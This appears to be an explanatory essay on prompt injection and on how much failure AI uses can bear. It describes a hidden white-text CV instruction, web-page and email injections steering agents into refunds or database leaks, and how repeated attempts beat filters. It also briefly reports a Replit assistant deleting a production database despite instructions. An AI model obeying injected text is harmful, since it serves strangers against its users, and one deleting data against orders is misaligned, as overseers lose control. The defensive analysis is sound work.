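# Prompt injection and reliability: when an AI system can tolerate occasional failures and when it cannot

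## What prompt injection is and how it differs from an ordinary error

A large language model is a program that takes in a sequence of text and produces a likely continuation. Prompt injection is an attack on software built around such a model. The attacker puts instructions in text that the model has to process, and the model follows them. The attacker may have no account on the system and no contact with the people who run it, because an email, a web page or a job application can contain the instructions.

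Simon Willison named prompt injection on 12 September 2022, the day after Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model, was told to translate a passage and instead followed an instruction inside it. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), Willison argued that this was a security exploit and named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a ranked list of risks in language-model applications. In August 2026 prompt injection came first for the third year in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Recorded incidents are still relatively few, so the ranking reflects practitioners' fears more than incident counts.

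### How an application assembles what the model reads

A model reads tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The application builds the sequence of tokens from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and any outside content the task requires. In 2022 developers simply joined these pieces as strings. Current models have role tags, special markers that label each piece as coming from the developer, the user or an outside source, but the pieces still form one sequence.

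A small online shop might use a model to handle customer email. The developer's instructions set out the refund policy, and a member of staff asks the assistant to clear the morning's inbox. The emails are outside content, which anyone can send. This assistant is an agent, meaning a language model that is connected to tools and takes several steps towards a goal. The model itself can only produce text, so to act it writes a tool call, a request that names a tool and fills in the details, such as a refund on a particular order. Ordinary software then carries out the request.

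*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle an agent follows. The agent receives its system prompt and user prompt, in some designs fetches documents or reasons about a plan, and then generates a tool call. The surrounding software executes the call and adds the result to the model's context, and the cycle repeats. Developers generally treat the prompts as trusted and tool results as untrusted, since nobody running the agent fully controls what comes back. But both stay in the same context, so an email that the shop's assistant opened at the second step is still there when the model writes a refund request at the fifth.

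### A CV with a hidden line

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), illustrates the attack with software that scores job applicants. The developer writes one instruction to judge whether a CV meets the employer's requirements, and the software adds each candidate's CV to it. One candidate hides a line of text in their CV telling the system to approve it for interview.

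A job candidate might hide an instruction in a CV by writing it in white text on a white page, so that a recruiter who opens the file doesn't notice it. Software that extracts the text and discards its colour passes the instruction to the model like any other sentence. The model then has two instructions, one from the developer and one from the candidate, and has to produce a continuation. If it produces an approval, the software records it. The candidate only has to submit a CV, as every applicant does, and doesn't need to break into any system.

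This is indirect prompt injection. The attack is in content that the system fetches or receives, and the system's user, here the recruiter, did not write it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and demonstrated attacks on real products, including Bing's chat service. An attacker can leave text on a public page for a search to retrieve, or send it directly to an assistant that reads email. The paper also showed that text on a web page could steer the chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser even when the person viewing the page could not see the text.

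In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the injected text into the application. The difference from indirect injection matters because an indirect attacker uses someone else's access. Any email to the shop could carry an indirect injection, since the customers who write are not the assistant's users, and the assistant can do things that no customer can.

People often confuse both forms with jailbreaking, in which someone tries to get past a model's safety training so that it produces material its developer taught it to refuse. Willison (2024) wrote a post complaining about the confusion. Under his definitions, reproduced on the web page *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if the application combines trusted and untrusted text. A jailbroken chatbot may explain how to make something dangerous, whereas an email assistant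 under injection may issue a refund to someone who should not have it. A filter for harmful content has nothing to flag in the second case, because issuing a refund is an ordinary act. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) draws the line differently and also counts a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged source, such as the developer.

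### Why SQL injection has a cure

Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. A website that looks up customers by name might take whatever the visitor types and paste it into a half-written SQL command. If the visitor types more SQL instead of a name, the database runs that too, and the attacker may be able to read or change everything in it. As with the CV, a program mixes its own instructions with a stranger's text, and the stranger's text takes effect as an instruction.

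Parameterised queries protect databases against SQL injection. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains that the developer first defines all of the SQL, with a placeholder for the visitor's input, and passes in the input afterwards, when it can no longer change the command. In OWASP's example, an attacker enters a user ID followed by a SQL condition that is always true. If this input were pasted directly into a command, the condition would change what the command does. With a parameterised query, the database looks for a user whose ID is that entire string. This defence doesn't depend on recognising suspicious input, so rewording the attack does not help.

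David C writes that SQL injection is now rare in websites, which is somewhat overstated. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), a ranking of common flaws, ranks it second, up from third the year before. Developers do have a fix for SQL injection, but it works only where they use it.

Willison hoped for the same in language models, an interface with separate inputs for instructions and data. Four days after naming the attack, he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to his first post saying that the two-input solution looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current model architectures. Separate input fields are not sufficient on their own. One variant of GPT-3 already accepted an instruction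 and an input separately, and injections placed in the input still worked.

The separation would have to hold inside the model, and the NCSC article argues that it does not. A database engine handles commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, whoever wrote it. Role tags are part of that text, and a model can learn to give them weight, but nothing forces it to treat text according to its tags.

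Ye and colleagues measured how the tags affect models' internal states. They trained simple classifiers on those states using identical passages under different tags, so the classifiers could learn only the tags' effect. They then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening. The classifiers identified text written in the style of a role as that role with an average probability of 85% under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% under a wrong tag, so the models were relying on the text's style. Attacks also succeeded more often as role confusion increased, with the success rate across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data rising from 2% where confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The gardening result comes from a single conversation and one small model, though the researchers report the same pattern in others.

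The telephone network once had the same problem. In the 1960s, people could make free calls from American pay phones by playing a tone of the right pitch into them, because the network carried its control signals on the same path as callers' voices (Schneier, 2024, *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*). AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but the trick stopped working only when a new system moved the signals to a separate channel. Schneier sees no way to make the same separation in current language models, because their usefulness comes from letting what they read change what they do.

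It follows from this argument that current models offer no guarantee against prompt injection, but not that attacks usually work. Developers train models to put instructions ahead of anything in the data that resembles one, mark outside text as data, and run detectors over it. A model with these defenses may ignore nearly every injected instruction, though how often it does so has to be measured. The claim that future models will also lack a guarantee is more tentative. David C says it is "very possible" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection. Schneier expects that some researcher will one day find out how to separate the two paths, but developers choosing a model today have to work without that separation.

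### The confused deputy

David C suggests dropping the SQL comparison and thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a term from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. The paper tells a "nearly true" story about a computing company called Tymshare, whose customers shared a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file for its debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it wrote debugging output over the billing records.

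Hardy concluded that the compiler acted with authority from two parties and could not keep the two apart. He proposed using a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it.

Like the compiler, the shop's assistant holds authority, in this case to pay refunds from the shop's money, and takes in text from customers. Nothing in a refund request it produces shows whether the shop's policy or a customer's planted sentence caused it. Hardy's colleagues could change the compiler to specify which authority it was using for each file. Nobody knows how to make the equivalent change to a language model, because the policy and the customer's text are mixed in the same computation that picks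 the next token. This is why David C calls models "inherently confusable".

He concludes that when a model can call tools, an injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to those tools. The shop should therefore assume that an injection could do anything a stranger could do at its refund screen. Limits in the surrounding software can reduce this worst-case harm, but the NCSC believes a language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

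### Ordinary errors and induced failures

A model can make mistakes without an attacker. The shop's assistant may misread an order number or refund the wrong item. These are ordinary errors, which no one set out to cause. Some kinds of email will produce more of them than others, but nobody is steering them towards the most expensive order in the database. A person who plants an instruction will target a valuable order.

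The difference between prompt injection and an ordinary error resembles an old contrast in computer security between Satan's computer and Murphy's computer. *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham's 1995 paper on cryptographic protocols, compares its task to programming a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". The paper calls the everyday counterpart Murphy's computer, which produces random errors and mistakes, as Schneier (2001) explains in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*.

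A case from a large British bank shows how much the risk from accidental errors can differ from the risk from deliberate attacks. The bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that cash machines could check it while the main computers were busy overnight. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. Accidental damage to a card would hardly ever have changed its account number to another customer's valid one, so the system could have run for years without a loss if everyone had been honest. Then a man with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN, and withdrew the victim's money. He taught others to do it, and at least two criminal trials followed.

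A language model can follow instructions in text it was only meant to read, and this weakness can lead to both ordinary errors and prompt injection. Suppose a customer forwards a courier's message that asks the recipient to reply and confirm a delivery date, and the shop's assistant does so. This is an ordinary error, because nobody attacked the assistant. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that retrieved text had already set off unwanted behaviour by accident. In a prompt injection, someone causes the failure deliberately. The shop therefore cannot use an error rate measured on everyday email to predict what will happen when a customer is trying to make the assistant fail.

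A reader commenting on Schneier's essay about data and control paths objected that human assistants fall for tricks too. Schneier replied that frequency was only part of the issue, and that we should also ask whether people and machines make the same kinds of mistakes. Employers have had a very long time to learn what kinds of mistakes people make.

### Attack success rate and utility

Two quantities describe how a system fares under attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defined both precisely for a test environment that researchers still use.

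AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, such as summarising a day's appointments, spread over four simulated settings: office work, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking. Each setting also has its own attacker's goals, such as sending money to a particular account. Pairing every user task with every attacker's goal in the same setting gives 629 scenarios. Ordinary code inspects the outcome of each one, because a language model acting as judge might itself fall for the injection. The researchers then report three figures:

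- Benign utility is the fraction of user tasks that the agent solves when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the fraction of scenarios in which the agent solves the user's task and the attack causes no side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the fraction of scenarios in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

The second and third figures need not add up to one, since an attack can fail to get the refund and still leave the customer's question unanswered.

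A success rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. If an attacker tries three wordings in one scenario and one works, the rate is one in three per attempt, but the scenario counts as a success. AgentDojo allows for counting by scenario when researchers try several attacks on the same one. The definition of success also varies. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which uses 130 of AgentDojo's pairings, reports a strict measure, which requires the agent to complete the attacker's goal with the correct details, and a relaxed one, which also counts botched attempts.

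The same paper gives a reason to read attack success and utility together. Under its default prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had an attack success rate of zero in the reported trials. The experimenters inspected the records and found that the model had often put off financial actions whose details were incomplete. They added a prompt telling it that it had enough information to act, so that they would not mistake inaction for resistance.

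## Working out how much error a use can bear

Organisations already plan for employees' mistakes by training staff, having them check one another's work and limiting what any one person can sign for. Russinovich, Salem and colleagues argue in *The Price of Intelligence* that anyone building on language models should likewise assume that the models will sometimes fail, and plan for it. Each use has its own tolerance for failure, which is how often and how badly the system can fail while the use is still worth having. This tolerance is easiest to work out for ordinary errors, which involve no attacker.

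### Questions to ask about each failure

A developer can list the ways a system might fail and judge how bad each one would be. An accuracy score doesn't measure severity, so two systems with the same score may not be interchangeable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, which takes seconds to fix. The other has permanently deleted shared documents and overwritten a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild.

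The developer should also ask whether anyone can undo the failure. In 2025, an AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Emails are also hard to take back. Russinovich and colleagues describe a customer-service model that has a company's internal price list in its context so that it can offer a discount. Even without an attack, the model might include the whole list in its reply to a customer, and that disclosure would be hard to undo.

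A customer who gets too small a refund will write back, but other errors may never be noticed. Russinovich and colleagues give the example of a medical text that prescribes an antibiotic for bacterial meningitis, together with a steroid to reduce complications. A model's summary might keep the antibiotic and leave out the steroid, and a doctor who read only the summary would see nothing wrong with it. Unnoticed errors also make the measured error rate lower than the true rate.

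The losses from a model's errors may fall on people who did not choose to use it. A company that counts only its own losses will then accept too many errors. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could buy a full-fare ticket to a family funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay, which left the customer with the whole loss. Before a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that the customer should have checked elsewhere. The tribunal rejected both arguments, held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay damages.

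The last question is how often the task runs. At an error rate of 1%, someone who asks a model for one recipe a week gets a bad one about every two years. At the same error rate, a company that uses a model to write 10,000 emails a month sends 100 bad ones on average. The number of steps in a task also matters. If an agent needs 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will finish only about 82% of its tasks without a mistake.

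### From brainstorming to unattended actions

The answers put common uses in a rough order, with brainstorming tolerating the most failure. Someone who asks for forty product names expects to throw most of them away, and a bad one takes a second to read. Rabanser and colleagues want agents to behave consistently in most settings, but they make an exception for brainstorming, because a tool that gives the same ideas every time is not much use.

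Drafts that a person checks come next. If the person catches an error, it only takes time to correct, but people miss some errors. Programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants while the assistants were still unreliable, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to human review.

Bulk sorting tolerates less error, because it is meant to save people from reading every item. If a shop's model sorts incoming emails into deliveries, returns and complaints, a misfiled email causes only a short delay, because someone at the wrong desk notices the mistake and forwards it. If an employer's model sorts CVs in much the same way and nobody reads the rejected ones, the employer can lose a good candidate to a sorting mistake and never find out.

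Unattended actions, such as paying refunds or deleting records, usually tolerate the least error. Rabanser and colleagues divide all uses into augmentation, where a person reviews the model's output before it takes effect, and automation, where the output is the final action. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

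Whether a person checks the output is a good first question to ask about a system, but the answer doesn't determine how much error the use can bear. A program that tags holiday photos unattended can be wrong one time in ten without much harm, while an error in a contract that a tired lawyer skims before signing can do a lot. To compare such cases, a developer has to estimate how much harm the failures would cause.

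### The expected-cost test

The simplest test is to deploy a system if, for the average task,

benefit > (failure rate × loss per failure) + cost of checking.

If a system can fail in several ways, the developer multiplies the rate of each kind of failure by the loss it causes and adds up the results. The developer should then compare this total with the expected loss without the system. If the staff who now do the work make as many mistakes of the same kind, switching to the model does not increase the loss from those mistakes.

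In an example with invented figures, the small shop's assistant answers 10,000 customer emails a month without anyone reviewing the replies. It saves $2 on each after paying for the model, or $20,000 a month. It gets 2% of the replies wrong, and each of these 200 replies costs the shop an average of $5 in corrections, apologies and small refunds. The errors therefore cost $1,000 a month, which leaves a net gain of $19,000.

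This leaves a lot of room for error. The shop saves $2 an email and loses an average of 10 cents to errors. At $5 per error, it would break even only if 40% of replies were wrong, though in practice customers would leave long before that, which would raise the cost of each error. At an error rate of 2%, the average wrong reply could cost up to $100 before the shop lost money.

The test also shows when checking is worth paying for. Having a person read every reply before it went out could save the shop at most 10 cents an email, which buys 18 seconds of work at $20 an hour, so checking everything would probably lose money. But suppose one email in a hundred concerns an expensive order, and a wrong reply to one of those costs $100. The average cost of a wrong reply could still be $5. The expected loss on each of these emails is $2, which cancels the whole saving and would pay for six minutes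 of someone's time, so the shop should have a person check them.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think autonomous operation in high-stakes contexts needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the unpredictability of the remaining failures stops mattering. For the shop, going from 98% to 99.9% would cut wrong replies from 200 to 10 a month and save $950. The saving is worthwhile, but the assistant pays for itself without it. The post also calls reliability non-negotiable for all customer-facing bots, which seems too strong for a bot whose typical mistake costs $5.

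### When one rare loss is ruinous

Now suppose the shop sells electric heaters and the manufacturer has recalled one model. Each email carries a one in ten million chance that the assistant tells a customer a recalled heater is safe, a fire follows, and the shop faces an uninsured claim for $2 million. The expected loss is 20 cents an email, or $2,000 a month. The net gain falls from $19,000 to $17,000, so by the expected-cost test the shop should still deploy the assistant.

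But the shop doesn't have $2 million. Over five years it will answer 600,000 emails, with about a 6% chance that one of them will bankrupt it. An average is a sensible guide when a business can absorb a bad month and earn the money back later, which a bankrupt business can't do. An insurer that covered thousands of such shops could go by the average, so the right insurance policy might change the decision.

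The shop cannot know that the chance is one in ten million, either. As a rule of thumb, someone who has seen no failures in *n* trials can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. To establish a rate below one in ten million, the shop would need 30 million emails without an error of this kind, or 250 years' worth. It would do better to send every email about a recalled product to staff than to estimate how rarely the assistant gets them wrong.

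An average error rate can also mislead when many errors have the same cause. If the shop changes its returns policy and the assistant goes on quoting the old one, every reply about returns is wrong until somebody notices. A developer who expected a steady 2% error rate would not have staff ready to deal with so many errors at once.

Ruinous failures need a separate limit, even when average performance is good. Rabanser and colleagues likewise leave safety out of their overall reliability score for agents, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average.

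### Error budgets and safety integrity levels

Engineers in other fields have quantified tolerable failure for decades. In site reliability engineering, which Google developed for running large online services, teams use an error budget. A team sets a target, such as 99.9% uptime, and the remaining 0.1% is the budget. Over 30 days, a 99.9% target allows about 43 minutes of downtime, and a 99.99% target allows a little over four.

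The team can spend this budget as it likes, and usually spends it on outages that follow new feature releases. Once the budget runs out, the team releases only urgent fixes until the service is back within its target. Teams don't aim for 100%, because each further improvement takes more effort than the last, and users wouldn't notice the difference when their own phones and home networks fail more often.

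The shop could give its assistant a budget of 200 wrong replies a month. If staff changed the assistant's instructions on the first of the month and it had made an estimated 150 errors by the tenth, they would reverse the change and make no other changes for a while. This works because one wrong reply does about as much harm as another. But the same budget would count the reply about the recalled heater as one error out of 200, however much harm it did.

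Under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, engineers first identify a hazard, such as a chemical reactor overheating, and decide how rare an accident has to be. From this they work out how reliable the safety function must be, such as the automatic closing of a shutdown valve. The standard groups these reliability requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The level depends on the chance that the function fails dangerously when needed if it has to act no more than once a year, and on the rate of dangerous failures per hour if it acts more often or continuously.

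| Level | Chance of dangerous failure each time the function is needed | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

(Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 requirement as a probability below 10⁻⁵, which is the lower limit of the per-demand band, not the upper.) The first column allows a SIL 1 function to fail almost one time in ten, but a safety function acts only after something else has gone wrong. If the reactor overheats once every ten years and the valve meets SIL 2, an accident should happen once every 1,000 to 10,000 years.

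The shop's assistant answers about 14 emails an hour around the clock, so at an error rate of 2% it sends a wrong reply every three or four hours. If every wrong reply were dangerous, the rate of dangerous failures would be roughly 28,000 times the highest that SIL 1 allows. The shop can tolerate the assistant's errors because almost none of them are dangerous, but a model with the same error rate could not replace the shutdown valve.

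The numbers in the standard don't carry over directly to agents. IEC 61508 also sets requirements for how engineers develop a system and how well the system detects its own faults. Rabanser and colleagues point out that classical reliability engineering needs a clear definition of failure, a known pattern of demands and fixed operating conditions, none of which anyone has settled for agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, or encounter a web page nobody anticipated. The shop is better placed than most because next month's emails will probably resemble this month's, but a new product line could change that.

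### Testing agents for reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. An agent is consistent if it behaves the same way when it repeats a task, and robust if it copes with changed conditions. It is predictable if its confidence is a good guide to whether it will succeed, and safe, in the narrow sense used here, if its failures do limited harm. They defined twelve metrics across these dimensions and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

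They used two existing benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that browses the web and handles files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. They kept only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, changed the format of the data and asked the agents how confident they were. A language model then checked the records for broken rules.

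The researchers measure whether an agent gets the same outcome each time by calculating (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeds at a task. Over five runs, an agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. They then average the scores over all tasks.

Failing every time earns full marks because failures that repeat are easier to manage. Two agents could both be 60% accurate, one by always succeeding on the same 60% of tasks and the other by succeeding on every task three times out of five. If the shop had the first agent, staff might learn that it always mishandles emails about two orders at once, and answer those themselves. With the second, two customers with the same complaint could get different answers, and nobody could know in advance which emails to keep from it.

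Scores for this kind of consistency range from 0.55 to 0.87 on the Princeton group's online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The blog post gave a lower range, 30% to 75%, because the original formula mistakenly gave a zero to any task with mixed results. The correction doesn't change the group's main finding that accuracy rose steadily over the period while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Most agents recovered well when a tool failed, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the request.

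The τ-bench results are the closest to the shop's situation. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that has since been superseded, completed 79.5% of the tasks and scored 0.83 for outcome consistency. It broke at least one rule in about one task in sixteen. Across all the models, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

These tasks are long conversations and harder than most of the shop's email, so their failure rate of one in five is not an estimate of the shop's. It does suggest that the shop should measure its error rate, especially for refunds, instead of assuming 2%. If the rate were 20.5%, the shop would still gain $9,750 a month, but only if the average error still cost $5.

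An agent that knew which of its answers were wrong could pass those emails to a person. Recent models have become better calibrated, so when they report 80% confidence, they are right closer to 80% of the time. But a model that completes 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is also well calibrated, and its confidence doesn't show which tasks to check. The researchers therefore take pairs of tasks, one that the agent completed and one that it failed, and measure how often it was more confident about the success. GPT-5.5 scored 72% on τ-bench, where guessing would give 50%, so if the shop sent the least confident replies to staff, it would catch some of the errors and miss many others.

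The study has weaknesses as a guide to deployment. Twenty-six tasks is a small sample, and the language model that judged the violations makes mistakes. The harm score gives the worst violations a weight of 1 and the mildest 0.25, so a deleted database counts as only four times as bad as a trivial slip. The researchers also say that their outlook could be wrong. If the current trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years. The researchers doubt this will happen because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before, but they have not shown this.

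### Why single-try accuracy hides inconsistency

More recent models make fewer mistakes, and a test published in November 2026 shows how much the remaining ones matter when every answer has to be right. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and those in each family test the same skill with different details. Each model answered every question six times.

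Researchers usually report such results as single-try accuracy, the chance that one answer to one question is correct. The five best models scored between 96% and 98%. Kelly and colleagues also used the six answers to calculate the chance that a model would answer every question in a family correctly on all four tries, or 16 correct answers out of 16. On this measure the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences between models on single tries also became large. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

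Single-try accuracy hides this because it averages over questions and attempts. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it has a 61% chance (0.97¹⁶) of getting 16 answers right in a row. If it always gets some questions right and always gets the others wrong, repeating a question makes no difference, and it has an 89% chance (0.97⁴) of getting a family of four right. The actual figure is 86%, much closer to 89% than to 61%, so the best models seem to fail mostly by getting the same questions wrong repeatedly. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions that a model never got right in six tries, and half to questions that it got right only sometimes.

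Asking a model three times and taking the majority answer can remove many random errors, but it doesn't help with questions the model always gets wrong, which need a different remedy.

Single-try accuracy is the right measure when the harm from each failure doesn't depend on the others. It suits the shop's monthly bill, because each wrong reply costs about $5. It overstates reliability for a task with 16 steps that must all succeed, or for any use in which one failure ruins the rest.

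The 86% doesn't measure reliability in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models find hard, keeping a question only if at least one of a set of mostly older models had got it wrong. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, and the shop's emails are mostly text. People working without calculators or other tools got 91% right on the 136 original questions from which the researchers made the variants, and nobody tested whether they would give the same answers again.

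In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. The shop's assistant could well make the same mistake with an email that looks like an ordinary refund request except for one unusual sentence. The shop could test for this by taking a sample of old emails, changing one detail in each, and running every version through the assistant several times.

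## How an attacker changes the calculation

Changing a detail in old emails shows how the shop's assistant handles unusual but honest customers. An attacker who wants a refund the shop doesn't owe them can try different versions of a request and keep using one that works. A low failure rate therefore protects the shop less against an attacker than against ordinary errors. How much less depends on how many attempts the attacker makes and how much each success costs the shop.

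### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each malicious email succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One email fails with probability 1 − *p*, two emails both fail with probability (1 − *p*)², and *n* emails all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is close to *n* times *p* while the result is small, so ten attempts at 0.1% each give about 1%. With more attempts, the chance approaches 100%. If a defence stops 99% of attacks, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting through by the 69th attempt and a 99.3% chance by the 500th.

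The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent of one another. Neither assumption is quite true, and tests of a real model show how much this matters.

### Repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5

The security company Gray Swan measured how often prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded after one, ten and 100 attempts. Anthropic released the model in November 2025 and has since replaced it with models that resist injection better. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results, which appear here beside the formula's predictions.

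| Attempts | Measured success rate | Prediction from the single-attempt rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The prediction for ten attempts is fairly close, but the one for 100 is far too high, most likely because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose no attack ever works in 37% of scenarios, and each attempt in the other 63% succeeds 7.5% of the time. On average, one attempt then succeeds 4.7% of the time, ten attempts succeed in 34% of scenarios, and 100 attempts succeed in 63%. These figures almost exactly match what Gray Swan measured. Other mixtures would fit the three numbers just as well, and real scenarios won't fall into two neat groups, but in any mixture of easy and hard scenarios, the early attempts break the easy ones and the later attempts are mostly against ones that hardly ever break. The formula treats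 every scenario as average, so it overstates the share that eventually fails.

The 4.7% rate is for strong attacks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), thousands of expert testers refined attacks on leading models in an online arena, and Gray Swan picked those that worked on several models. Most people who email a shop could not write attacks this good. But Gray Swan did not pick the attacks for their effect on Opus 4.5 in particular, and Anthropic expects that a determined attacker with time to work on specific weaknesses would do better.

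Anthropic also used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks to the model it is attacking. On coding tasks, with Opus 4.5 in its standard mode, Shade succeeded 0.7% of the time with one attempt and 17.5% of the time with 200. The formula predicts about 75% for 200 attempts. An attacker who learns from failed attempts should succeed more often than the formula predicts, so the differences between scenarios seem to have had a larger effect than Shade's learning.

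This should give a developer little comfort. In the example with two groups, applications in the vulnerable group are almost certain to fail within 100 attempts and the others never fail, so the 63% average describes neither group. Attackers can also look for the vulnerable applications and target only those. The shop needs the attack success rate for its own assistant, with its own instructions and tools, and the formula gives a reasonable first estimate for that single system.

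### A thousand malicious emails

Suppose that in one month the shop's assistant receives 1,000 malicious emails on top of its 10,000 ordinary ones, and that each malicious email independently has a 0.2% chance of succeeding. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented. The assistant gets ordinary replies wrong ten times as often, so by the standards of the last section it is very reliable against attacks.

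If the worst an injection can do is obtain a $500 refund, the shop should expect two successful injections, which cost it $1,000. Its monthly gain falls from $19,000 to $18,000, so it should still keep the assistant.

Suppose the model, the emails and the success rate stay the same, but the assistant can also read the whole customer database, and one successful injection can make it send the database to a stranger. Compensation, legal fees and lost business would cost the shop $2 million. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, so the expected loss is about $1.7 million. This calculation counts the loss only once because a second leak of the same database would add little.

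To break even, the shop would have to keep the monthly chance of a leak below $19,000 divided by $2 million, or just under 1%. With 1,000 malicious emails, the attacker's success rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000, roughly 200 times lower than we assumed. Even this would be a poor target, because it leaves about a 44% chance of a leak over five years, and a single leak would bankrupt the shop.

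The refund estimate is also weak because it assumes that attackers learn nothing from a success. If one of them finds a wording that works half the time and 100 people use it, the shop pays out $25,000, which is more than the assistant earns the shop in a month. The $500 limit on each refund protects the shop only if something also limits the number of refunds.

### Is 99% a failing grade?

Willison has long argued that partial protection isn't good enough in security. In a late 2023 interview with RedMonk, *Simon Willison on Industry’s Tardy Response to the AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, he says that if a defence fails 1% of the time, attackers will keep trying until they find an attack that gets through. They can save it, sell it, or post it on Reddit, where thousands of people can use it at once. He adds that if defences against SQL injection had worked only 99% of the time, thieves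 would have taken all our data years ago.

In June 2025 Willison applied the argument to companies that advertise their detection products as catching 95% of attacks. He wrote, "In web application security 95% is very much a failing grade." Elsewhere, he calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless".

An attacker needs 20 attempts on average to get past a filter that stops 95% of attacks, and 100 to get past one that stops 99%. If each attempt costs a cent, the better filter raises the attacker's bill from 20 cents to a dollar, which won't deter anyone who wants a customer database. So Willison is right when one success is ruinous. In the shop's case, even a filter that stops 99.8% of attacks leaves an 86% chance of losing the database.

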